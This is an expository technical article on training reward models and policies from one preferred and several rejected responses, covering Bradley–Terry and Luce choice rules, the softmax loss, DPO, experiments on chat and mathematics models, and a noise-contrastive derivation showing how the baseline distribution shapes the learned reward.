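# Learning rewards from one preferred response and several sampled rejected ones

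## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and the loss with several rejected responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Judges compare answers to the same question and mark the ones they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. The method suits tasks where nobody can write down what makes an answer good but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. It became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of post-training, which follows a language model's initial training on raw text. The other parts are imitation of sample answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

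Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. A less common loss compares one preferred response with several rejected ones at once, using a single softmax (a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one). Both losses come from the same theory of choice, which is decades older than language models, and the pairwise loss is the special case with only one rejected response.

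### The two stages of RLHF

A language model takes a prompt, x, and generates a response, y, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt and the response so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a language model is a probability distribution over responses, π(y|x). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) starts from this definition in one of the first applications of RLHF to language. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is usually called a "policy", and the reference policy, π_ref, is the language model before preference training.

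In the first stage, developers fit the reward model. They sample responses from the reference policy, show them to a judge and record the choice. The reward model r(x,y) is typically the language model itself with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. It learns from comparisons because absolute scores work badly. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

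In the second stage the language model trains against the reward model, with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The quantity to maximise is the average, over prompts and over the policy's own responses, of

r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The second term averages out to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, so a larger β penalizes moving away from the reference policy more strongly. The penalty is there mainly because the reward model learned from responses of the reference policy, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike anything in its training data. In some of the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the judges rated only the style of a continuation, and the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

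### From two options to several

Even careful judges disagree about which response is best. When the researchers on that project each chose the best of four responses, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on a summarisation task. No reward function could predict every one of those choices, so the first stage needs a rule that turns scores into the probability that each response is chosen.

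For two options the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge prefers y0 to y1) = exp r(x,y0) / [exp r(x,y0) + exp r(x,y1)] = σ(r(x,y0) − r(x,y1)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. The model is older than its name. Zermelo set it out in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Fitting it by maximum likelihood, that is, choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, gives the pairwise loss:

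pairwise loss = −log σ(r(x,y0) − r(x,y1)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 when it scores two points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it. Lambert calls reward models trained with this loss the most common kind.

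A rival model by Thurstone and Mosteller uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic curve. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar fits, so there is little reason to prefer either for pairs alone. But the logistic form extends very easily to larger sets of options, through a rule that Luce published in 1959.

Luce imagined choosing from a large set in two steps, first narrowing it to a subset and then choosing within that subset. His choice axiom requires the probability of ending with a given option to equal the product of the probabilities of the two steps, whichever subset is used. It follows that each option has a positive strength, and that the probability of choosing an option from any set is its strength divided by the total strength of the set. The odds between two options therefore do not depend on the other options available, which is a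 strong assumption about judges that economists have long criticised. If each strength is the exponential of a utility, Luce's rule becomes the multinomial logit model of economics, which neuroscientists and psychologists call the softmax, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) explain in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*.

The same probabilities can also come from a model in which a judge's impression of each response is its true utility plus a random error, and the judge picks the response with the highest impression. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side), the choices follow Luce's rule exactly. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the latent-variable reading of the model. In this reading, the error term represents disagreement among labellers, and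 the reward model tries to estimate the true utilities.

Now take a preferred response y0 and N rejected responses y1 to yN, and let exp r(x,y) be the strength of each. The probability that Luce's rule gives to the choice of y0 among all N+1 is a softmax, and minus its logarithm is the softmax loss:

softmax loss = −log { exp r(x,y0) / [exp r(x,y0) + exp r(x,y1) + … + exp r(x,yN)] }.

When N = 1, the denominator has two terms. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp r(x,y0) gives 1 / (1 + exp(r(x,y1) − r(x,y0))), which is σ(r(x,y0) − r(x,y1)), so the loss reduces to the pairwise loss.

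The loss with several rejected responses was used early in RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model with N = 3, on choices of the best of four responses, though their printed formula lacks the minus sign that a loss needs. According to *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023), work on summarisation switched to pairs soon afterwards. Pairs are still the standard case in Lambert's book, which includes losses over larger groups among the variants.

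A judge may also rank all the responses instead of only picking the best. The Plackett–Luce model covers this case by applying Luce's rule repeatedly. It multiplies the probability of choosing the top-ranked response from the full set by the probability of choosing the second-ranked response from those left, and so on until the ranking is complete. The softmax loss is minus the logarithm of the first factor in that product.

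### A worked example

Suppose that a reward model gives the preferred response a score of 1 and three rejected responses scores of 0.5, −1 and −3.

| Response | Reward r | exp r | Probability of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| y0 (preferred) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.57 |
| y1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.34 |
| y2 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| y3 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The exponentials add up to 4.78, and each response's probability is its exponential divided by that total. The loss is −log 0.57, or about 0.57. The probability and the loss round to the same figure by coincidence.

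The rejected responses contribute very unequally to the loss. Removing y3 lowers it only to 0.55, while removing y1 lowers it to 0.14. With y1 as the only rejected response, the loss is the pairwise loss, 0.47, so y1 accounts for most of the total. The odds of y0 over y1 are 1.65 to 1 whichever other responses are included, as Luce's axiom requires.

The probabilities also determine how a training step changes the scores. The slope of the loss with respect to a rejected response's score is that response's probability. For the preferred response, the slope is its probability minus one. Gradient descent therefore pushes r(x,y0) up with a weight of 0.43 and the other three scores down with weights of 0.34, 0.08 and 0.01. The downward weights add up to the upward weight because adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss. As the score of y0 rises relative to the others, all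 the weights shrink, so an example that the model already gets right by a wide margin changes the model very little.

### The optimal policy and its normalising constant

So far the softmax has had a short list of responses in its denominator. The second stage of RLHF leads to a similar expression with every possible response in it. For a fixed reward function, the policy that maximises the penalised reward has an exact formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive in *Direct Preference Optimization*, following earlier work:

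π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses y. The best policy takes the reference policy and reweights it, raising responses with high rewards and lowering the others. A small β makes the reweighting steep, and a large one keeps the policy close to where it started.

Solving the formula for r(x,y) and substituting it into the penalised reward turns the objective for each prompt into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence from π to π*. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique optimum.

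The normalising constant Z(x) makes the reweighted probabilities add up to one, and equals the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over responses from the reference policy. If we fold β into the reward and replace π_ref with a general distribution q, the optimum becomes q(y|x) exp(r(x,y)) / Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a language model. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the vocabulary held 50,257 tokens and a response was 24 tokens long. That allows about 7 × 10^112 different responses, and longer responses would allow even more. The exact sum would need a pass through the reward model for each one. Most are gibberish with almost no probability under the reference policy, but the plausible ones are still far too many to list.

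### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to use the formula without computing the constant. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is unknown, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the resulting pairwise loss, with β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] as the reward, where π is now the policy being trained. Because this reward is computed directly from the probabilities of the policy and the reference policy, DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the two-stage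 method.

The same step works with several rejected responses. Each term in the softmax carries the same factor of Z(x) to the power β, above the line and below it, and the factor drops out:

−log { [π(y0|x)/π_ref(y0|x)]^β / Σ [π(yi|x)/π_ref(yi|x)]^β }, with i running from 0 to N.

Rafailov and colleagues give the version for full Plackett–Luce rankings, and this expression comes from its first factor. The worked example carries over unchanged if we read its scores as β times a log ratio. At β = 0.1, the default in their experiments, the half-point gap between y0 and y1 means training has multiplied the odds of y0 over y1 by e^5, or about 148, relative to the reference policy. The weights carry over too. For a pair, the weight on each example is the probability that the current policy's implied rewards give to the wrong choice. In the DPO experiments, a simpler version without this weight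 could make the language model degenerate, which suggests that the weight matters.

One formula can therefore train either a reward model or a policy. When a judge has looked at all N+1 responses and picked one, the denominator sums over the options the judge had. When the rejected responses are samples from a distribution q that no judge has looked at, the sum can estimate the constant that nobody can compute, and what the model learns then depends on q. Three practical decisions remain. The first is whether to put several rejected responses in one softmax or split the same data into pairs. The second is which distribution to sample them from, since a response like y1 can supply most of the loss and one like y3 almost none. The third is how many to use, since each one adds computation to every training step.

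## One choice among several responses, or many separate pairs

### Why judges see several responses at once

Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four responses because reading the prompt takes the same time however many responses follow it. Each choice compares the winner with three other responses. To get the same three comparisons from separate pairs, labellers would have to read the prompt three times instead of once, and six responses instead of four. Picking from four saves the most time when prompts are long, as in summarisation, for which the project collected 60,000 labels. The style tasks had short prompts and needed only 5,000.

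Some of the same researchers switched to pairs a year later. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sent labellers batches of paired summaries of Reddit posts and trained the reward model to predict the log odds that a labeller would prefer one summary to the other. This makes the difference between two scores easy to interpret, but it is a weak reason to limit comparisons to two responses, because under Luce's rule the difference between any two scores is a log odds however many responses are in the set.

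Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) returned to larger sets in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To collect comparisons faster, they showed labellers four to nine responses at a time and asked for a full ranking. They then split each ranking of K responses into its K(K−1)/2 pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine, and trained on the pairwise loss.

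At first, they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Each response belongs to K−1 pairs, so the model could train on the same response up to eight times in that pass. They then kept all the pairs from a prompt together as one batch element and averaged the pairs' losses. This improved accuracy and log loss on held-out data. It also took less computation, because the network scores each response once and reuses that score in every pair. A softmax over the same responses needs the same scores, so computation is not a reason to choose one loss over the other.

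Judges don't seem to be more consistent on pairs either, once guessing is taken into account. Ouyang and colleagues report that researchers in the summarisation project agreed with one another on 73% of pairs, against about 60% for the four-way choices of Ziegler and colleagues. Guessing gives 50% on pairs and 25% on four-way choices, so both figures are a little under half of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. This is only a rough check, because the people and the texts differed.

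As of 2025, Lambert describes grouping pairs by prompt as the usual practice for reward models, with one averaged update per prompt regardless of how many responses it has. DPO practice is often cruder. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Preference Optimization* that standard implementations keep only the best and worst responses to each prompt. Algorithms for training on reasoning problems already work with groups because they sample several answers to each problem, and most of the recent interest in the softmax comes from this kind of training.

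### The same directions, different weights

The weights in the worked example follow a general rule. If the softmax gives response y_i probability p_i, gradient descent raises the preferred score with weight 1 − p_0 and lowers each rejected score with weight p_i. This follows from the loss, log Σ exp(r(x,y_i)) − r(x,y_0), where i runs from 0 to N. The derivative of the first term with respect to r(x,y_i) is p_i, and the second term subtracts 1 only for the preferred response, y_0.

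A reward model can't move its scores directly. It can only change its parameters, and each change affects many scores at once. Because 1 − p_0 equals the sum of the other probabilities, the direction of the parameter update is

Σ p_i [∇r(x,y0) − ∇r(x,y_i)], with i running from 1 to N,

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters. Now split the same choice into N pairs, each setting y0 against one rejected response, and add up the pairwise losses. The update has the same form, with σ(r(x,y_i) − r(x,y0)) in place of p_i. Both losses push along the same N directions and differ only in the weight they give to each.

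With the scores from the worked example, where the preferred response scored 1, the two sets of weights compare as follows.

| Rejected response | Reward r | Weight in the softmax loss | Weight in separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| y2 | −1 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| y3 | −3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total, pushing y0 up | | 0.43 | 0.51 |

(The totals come from unrounded weights.) Every softmax weight is smaller than the corresponding pair weight, because its denominator contains all four responses instead of two. A developer can offset a difference in overall size by changing the learning rate, so the relative weights matter more. The softmax gives y1 about 4.5 times as much weight as y2, while the separate pairs give y1 about 3.2 times as much weight as y2.

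The two losses differ more when the model is badly wrong. Suppose the preferred response scores 0 and two rejected ones score 3 and 5. Separate pairs give the rejected responses weights of 0.95 and 0.99, so the update pushes both scores down at nearly full strength. The softmax gives them weights of 0.12 and 0.88, so most of the update goes to lowering the higher score, and the other response's weight grows as that score falls. Whether this is good depends on whether the top-scoring rejected response really is worse than the preferred one.

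When all scores are equal, the softmax loss and the pairwise loss each treat all rejected responses alike. DPO training starts in this state because the policy equals the reference policy, which makes every implied reward zero. Any advantage of the softmax loss over the pairwise loss can therefore appear only after training has separated the scores.

### What is lost by splitting

The softmax loss is never larger than the sum of the pairwise losses on the same responses. Let a_i = exp(r(x,y_i) − r(x,y0)). The softmax loss is then log(1 + a_1 + … + a_N), and the sum of the pairwise losses is

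log [(1 + a_1)(1 + a_2) … (1 + a_N)].

With two or more rejected responses, multiplying out the brackets gives 1 + a_1 + … + a_N plus products of two or more of the a_i, all positive. In the worked example, the pairwise losses therefore add up to 0.62, while the softmax loss is 0.57. The difference shrinks as the preferred response scores further above the rejected ones, because the a_i become small and their products become smaller still.

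The two losses in the example correspond to probabilities of 0.57 and 0.54. The lower figure is the probability that y0 would win three separate contests with a fresh judgement each time. But the judge made only one choice. In the latent-variable reading of Luce's rule, the judge formed a single impression of y0, and an error that made this impression too favourable helped y0 against all three rivals at once. Its wins therefore tend to occur together, which explains the inequality: the probability of beating all three rivals is higher than the product of the three separate probabilities. With four equally good responses, the true probability of beating all three is 1/4, compared with 1/8 for the product of three even chances.

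Counting pairs therefore overstates the evidence. The reward-model data of Ouyang and colleagues covered 33,000 training prompts with four to nine responses each, which makes roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. Those pairs came from only about 33,000 labelling tasks.

Splitting does not bias the estimate, at least if Luce's rule holds. The odds between two responses then don't depend on the others on offer, so each pair's loss is right on average. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked this out for full rankings. They compared maximum likelihood under the Plackett–Luce model with the InstructGPT method of splitting each ranking into pairs, and proved that both converge to the true reward. For the split method they bound the error, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

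C √[(d + log(1/δ)) / n],

where C is a constant, n is the number of ranked prompts and d is the number of features in the reward. To halve this bound, a developer would need roughly four times as many rankings. The error here is a weighted one that counts most in the directions the data cover well.

They also proved that, from the same rankings, the full likelihood gives estimates with the smaller variance in large samples. This is expected because maximum likelihood is generally the most efficient method when its model is true. The proof assumes that judges follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, as if training changed only the last layer of the network. Zhu and colleagues checked the result on simulated data.

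The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference. When all responses have equal true rewards, it can be calculated by hand, and it depends on what the judge was asked to do. If the judge only picks the best response, there is no difference. With N rejected responses, the softmax loss pushes the winner up by N/(N+1) and each loser down by 1/(N+1), while the pairs push by N/2 and 1/2. The pairs' pushes are all larger by the same factor, which doesn't change where the estimate settles. If the judge ranks all the responses, splitting the ranking into pairs retains about 94% of the available information for rankings of four and about 88% for rankings of nine, so a developer who splits would need roughly 6% or 14% more rankings for the same precision. Unequal rewards would change these figures, and training a large network for one pass is far from the theory's conditions, but the figures suggest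 that statistical efficiency alone is a modest reason to prefer the joint loss.

An accurate reward estimate also doesn't guarantee a good policy. For paired data, Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which the policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons it learns from. Their remedy, called pessimism, lowers the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly. They recommend it for rankings too, whichever of the two losses produced the estimate.

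### Experiments on chat models

The early experiments used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which later systems have long surpassed. They are worth reading mainly for how they compared the losses.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, all scored by GPT-4 from 0 to 10. Their loss, InfoNCA, puts all four responses into one softmax and trains the model's probabilities towards target probabilities, which a second softmax computes from GPT-4's scores. A temperature α sets how strongly the targets favour higher-scored responses. As α approaches zero, the highest-scored response gets all of the target probability and InfoNCA becomes the ordinary softmax loss, which with two responses is DPO.

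The comparison included three versions of DPO. The standard version paired the best response with one other chosen at random. The second paired the best response with each of the other three, and the third used all six possible pairs of the four responses.

| Loss | MT-bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (%) | Human preference over standard DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
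| DPO, best against each of three | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA, all four in one softmax | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |

InfoNCA came out ahead on the two tests that GPT-4 judged. MT-bench has only 80 tasks, so a lead of a quarter of a point is not overwhelming. In the human evaluation, the best response paired with each of the others did slightly better than InfoNCA. (NCA, a related loss in the same paper that fits the absolute score of each response, reached 7.52 on MT-bench.)

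The experiment also changed two things at once, since InfoNCA used the size of GPT-4's scores and DPO used only their order. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference in results to theory, because InfoNCA converges to the optimal policy under ideal conditions and they argue that DPO on combined pairs has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues proved that split pairs do converge, and the two conclusions seem to differ because of the labels. Zhu and colleagues assume a noisy judge that picks a slightly better response only slightly more than half of the time, so how often a response wins shows how large each gap is. GPT-4's scores supply one fixed order, so a pair label treats a 9 against an 8 exactly like a 9 against a 2, and the pairwise loss keeps rewarding the model for widening both gaps.

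InfoNCA avoids this because its targets are soft, which doesn't require a softmax over four responses. For a pair with scores s_1 and s_2, the target probability for the first response would be σ((s_1 − s_2)/α), and a loss over pairs with these targets would have the same ideal solution as InfoNCA. The baselines did not include this loss, which would have isolated the effect of the softmax. Another result suggests that the softmax helps. With two responses per prompt, InfoNCA scored 7.38 on MT-bench, barely above standard DPO, so soft targets alone added little. With three and four responses, it scored 7.59 and 7.63.

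Gupta and colleagues got less encouraging results on the same dataset. They trained Mistral and Llama-3 models with several losses, including a softmax that compared one response with the rest and used no soft targets. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, the softmax-trained Mistral model won 15.2% of comparisons and the Llama-3 model won 17.3%. With DPO on all pairs, they won 14.9% and 16.3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder questions, Mistral scored 10.1% with the softmax and 8.8% with DPO on all pairs, while Llama-3 scored 15.9% and 13.7%. This experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss because both methods used the same responses, although DPO on all pairs also compared rejected responses with each other.

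However, plain DPO with one pair per prompt beat the softmax in three of these four cases, with Arena-Hard scores of 12.7% and 18.5%. InfoNCA also fell behind DPO on both tests. So the softmax seems to have been the better way to use all four responses, although in this setting using only two often worked better.

The method that Gupta and colleagues proposed sets a whole group of preferred responses against a group of rejected ones. Its loss is minus the log of the preferred group's share of the total:

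−log [Σ exp r(x,y) over preferred responses / Σ exp r(x,y) over all responses].

This loss had an 18.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with both models, higher than any other loss mentioned so far. Under its formula, the preferred group's share grows when any member's score rises, and training mostly raises the preferred response that already scores highest. A good response can therefore keep a low score with little penalty.

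In *MPPO*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also used Llama-3 and UltraFeedback. Their best "pair-wise" loss scored 6.16 on MT-bench and won 21.6% on Arena-Hard, against 5.87 and 5.4% for their "list-wise" loss. This seems to favour pairs, but neither label quite fits the distinction between pairs and a softmax. The list-wise loss is the full Plackett–Luce likelihood of a ranking, so it also learns the order of the rejected responses. The pair-wise loss is a single logistic function of N times the preferred score minus the sum of the rejected scores, so it pushes all the rejected responses down equally.

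When Xie and colleagues split the data into pairs, matching the best response with each of the others, the results were 5.84 and 5.1%, almost the same as for the list-wise loss, which uses the joint likelihood. A third kind of loss did better than both.

This may be because they scored each response by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which always lies between 0 and 1, instead of by a log probability. With such scores, a softmax can weight one response at most e (about 2.7) times as much as another. In their training curves, the scores mostly stayed between 0.05 and 0.4, which keeps the ratio below 1.5. The softmax is then nearly flat, so it gives little extra weight to a hard negative (a rejected response that the model scores nearly as high as the preferred one, or higher). The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the softmax loss with log-ratio scores like those used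 in DPO.

### Experiments on reasoning problems

*ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison. It trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model generated eight solutions. Those with the highest reward counted as preferred and the rest as rejected. The loss used a separate softmax to compare each preferred solution with all the rejected ones, then averaged over the preferred solutions. The scores were log ratios as in DPO, but with the previous version of the policy in place of the reference policy.

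Zhang and Stratos compared losses using the same model and the same rule for selecting problems. They changed only how the preferred and rejected solutions entered the loss. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, including on two editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| Loss | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each preferred solution against all rejected ones | 51.7 | 44.2 | 62.9 |
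| The same, with the other preferred solutions in the denominator | 48.3 | 37.5 | 60.6 |
| One random pair | 48.3 | 35.8 | 60.2 |
| Average over all pairs | 46.7 | 37.5 | 60.2 |

Here the softmax beat pairs by 2.7 points on the same kind of data, without extra information from scores. Using every pair did no better than using one at random, although a group of eight solutions can contain up to 16 pairs. This fits the argument that pairs from one prompt add much less than you would expect from their number.

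The method in the second row of the table is also a softmax, but it lets correct solutions compete with one another, so raising one pushes the others down. That change removed 2.3 points of the 2.7-point gain. The benefit seems to depend on keeping other good responses out of the denominator, so simply replacing pairs with a softmax over all responses may not give the same gain.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the difference of 6.7 points on the 2025 edition amounts to two problems. The two AIME tests account for nearly three-quarters of the gap in the average. Zhang and Stratos evaluated each model four times, but this doesn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. The choice of training problems also mattered more than the choice of loss. Their full method, which adds a small margin to the scores, averaged 63.0 when it kept only problems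 on which at least half of the solutions were wrong, and 58.9 when it also accepted easier problems.

The paper's headline result combines the effect of the loss with the effects of these other choices. The full method scored 63.0, 5.2 points above a separate DPO baseline at 57.8. That baseline also averaged over all pairs, but it selected problems differently. Based on the controlled comparison, the loss accounts for about half of the 5.2 points.

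*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) analyzes a related case, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), one of the most widely used algorithms for training on checkable answers. GRPO generates a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. The paper shows that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, GRPO in effect increases the average score of the correct answers minus the average score of the wrong ones. Every wrong answer in a group gets the same weight, however likely the model is to produce it. The paper's alternative, ConSPO, uses a softmax for each correct answer against the wrong ones, with the weights derived above. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ConSPO averaged 44.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.7% when the plain difference replaced the softmax.

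This comparison isolates the loss, but it can't show that a softmax works better than separate pairs, because it tests the softmax against a linear difference. Like the softmax, and unlike the linear difference, the pairwise loss has weights that adapt to the scores. The paper attributes the gain to larger updates for wrong answers with high scores, but its settings make that hard to believe. ConSPO scores an answer by its average log probability per token and divides by a temperature of 10 before applying the softmax. If the averages for two wrong answers differ by 0.5, which would be a wide gap for such scores, their weights differ by only 5%.

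A more likely cause is that the two losses weight whole questions differently. With eight answers per question, GRPO's formula gives a weight of 0.33 both to a question with one correct answer and to a question with seven. A nearly flat softmax gives these questions weights of about 0.88 and 0.50, respectively, so training concentrates on the questions that the model usually gets wrong.

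## How the baseline distribution enters the normalising constant

In the experiments on chat and reasoning, a person, a model or a program had judged every response. The softmax loss also makes sense when nobody has judged the rejected ones. For example, a developer may have one good answer to each prompt, perhaps from an expert, and a language model that can generate any number of others. Luce's rule doesn't cover this case because no judge chose among the N+1 responses. The same formula can be derived by a different argument, under which the meaning of the reward depends on the baseline distribution q.

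### Guessing which response came from the target

Assume that the preferred response is one draw from the target distribution,

p(y|x) = q(y|x) exp r(x,y) / Z(x),

and that the N rejected responses are independent draws from q. Now shuffle all N+1 responses. An observer who knows p and q, but not the original order, tries to work out which response came from p.

If it was y_i, all the others came from q, and the probability of drawing this particular set is p(y_i|x) times the product of q(y_j|x) over every j other than i. Before looking at the responses, the observer has no reason to favour any position, so each has a prior probability of 1/(N+1). Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood for each position and divides by the total over all positions. The priors are equal and cancel, which leaves

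P(y_i came from p) = p(y_i|x) Π_{j≠i} q(y_j|x) / Σ_k [p(y_k|x) Π_{j≠k} q(y_j|x)],

with k running from 0 to N. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by the product of all N+1 values of q gives

P(y_i came from p) = [p(y_i|x)/q(y_i|x)] / Σ_k [p(y_k|x)/q(y_k|x)].

By the definition of the target, p(y|x)/q(y|x) equals exp r(x,y) / Z(x). Every term contains the same Z(x), so it cancels:

P(y_i came from p) = exp r(x,y_i) / Σ_k exp r(x,y_k).

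The softmax loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for y0. Dai and Du (2026) give the same derivation in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, a tutorial on models that define probabilities only up to a constant. They call the method ranking noise-contrastive estimation (ranking NCE) because the model has to pick real data out of artificial noise.

The derivation assumes only independent draws and a uniform prior, with no need for utilities, random errors or a choice axiom. Z(x) cancels completely, but the baseline q is absent from the formula only because r already measures each response relative to q. Changing the baseline therefore changes r.

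### What the reward measures

In training, the model has to learn r from examples. For any set of responses, its softmax gives one probability to each candidate, and Bayes' rule with the true p and q gives the correct probabilities. Averaged over many examples, the loss is the cross-entropy between the two, which is smallest when they agree. If they agree on every set, then for any two responses y and y′,

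r(x,y) − r(x,y′) = log [p(y|x)/q(y|x)] − log [p(y′|x)/q(y′|x)].

The learned reward is therefore the log ratio of target to baseline, plus a constant for each prompt:

r(x,y) = log [p(y|x)/q(y|x)] + c(x).

The constant c(x) remains free because only differences between scores affect the loss.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C.

| Response | q | exp r | q × exp r | Target p |
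|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

The products add up to Z = 1.8, and the target is uniform. A and C each make up a third of the preferred responses, but the reward of C is higher by log 6, or about 1.79, because C is much more common among the preferred responses than in the baseline. With one rejected response per example, C is preferred and A rejected in 1/3 × 0.6 = 20% of examples, and the reverse happens in 1/3 × 0.1 = 3.3%. So C is preferred in six out of seven examples that pair it with A, which matches σ(log 6) = 6/7.

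If we keep the same preferred responses but draw the rejected ones uniformly, "C preferred, A rejected" and "A preferred, C rejected" each occur in 1/9 of examples. The same is true of every other pair, so training with this loss gives all three responses equal rewards.

Both sets of rewards are correct for their own baseline. Multiplying q by (1, 2, 6) gives the uniform target after normalisation, and so does multiplying the uniform distribution by equal weights. Errors arise when a developer learns a reward against one baseline and uses it with another. Suppose the second stage of RLHF, with β = 1, starts from a reference policy equal to q. With exp r = (1, 2, 6), the optimal policy is the uniform target. The rewards learned from uniform negatives are all equal, so training with them leaves the policy at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the preference data has no effect.

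The same derivation explains the soft targets in InfoNCA, the loss that uses GPT-4's scores. Chen and colleagues have several responses from the baseline and no draw from the target, which they define as the baseline times exp(score/α), normalised. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each response would be the target draw, and these probabilities are the soft targets. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the learned reward equals the score divided by α, plus an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The proof relies on the responses being draws from the baseline.

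### The softmax sum as an estimate of Z(x)

Maximum likelihood would fit the target directly. Its loss for one preferred response is

−log p(y0|x) = −log q(y0|x) − r(x,y0) + log Z(x).

The first term doesn't depend on the reward model, so training can ignore it. The last one does, and it requires the average of exp r(x,y) over all responses from q. The obvious substitute is an average over a sample:

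Ẑ(x) = [exp r(x,y0) + exp r(x,y1) + … + exp r(x,yN)] / (N+1).

Putting Ẑ(x) in place of Z(x) gives the softmax loss minus log(N+1), and that extra constant has no effect on training.

The estimate Ẑ looks flawed because it includes y0, which was drawn from the target rather than from q. Target draws have higher rewards on average, so Ẑ tends to be too large. In the example, exp r averages 1.8 under q and 3 under the target. At the true rewards, Ẑ then averages 2.4 with one rejected response, 2.1 with three and 1.92 with nine.

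Leaving y0 out of the sum would remove this error but cause a worse one. With N = 1, the loss would become r(x,y1) − r(x,y0), which training could lower without limit by raising r(x,y0) relative to r(x,y1). Keeping exp r(x,y0) in the sum prevents this, because the sum is then always larger than that term and the loss can't fall below zero.

The maximum likelihood gradient raises the score of the preferred response and lowers every response's score in proportion to its probability under the current model, q(y|x) exp r(x,y) / Z(x). Importance sampling, a standard way of estimating averages under one distribution with draws from another, would estimate the downward part from the negatives alone, with weights proportional to exp r. A single negative always gets a weight of 1, whatever its score. In the example, even when the rewards are already right, the average step would keep pushing C up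 by 1/3 − 0.1 = 0.23 and A down by 0.6 − 1/3 = 0.27 indefinitely. With two negatives, the weight on C at the true rewards averages 0.16, far below the correct 1/3. This bias disappears only as N goes to infinity.

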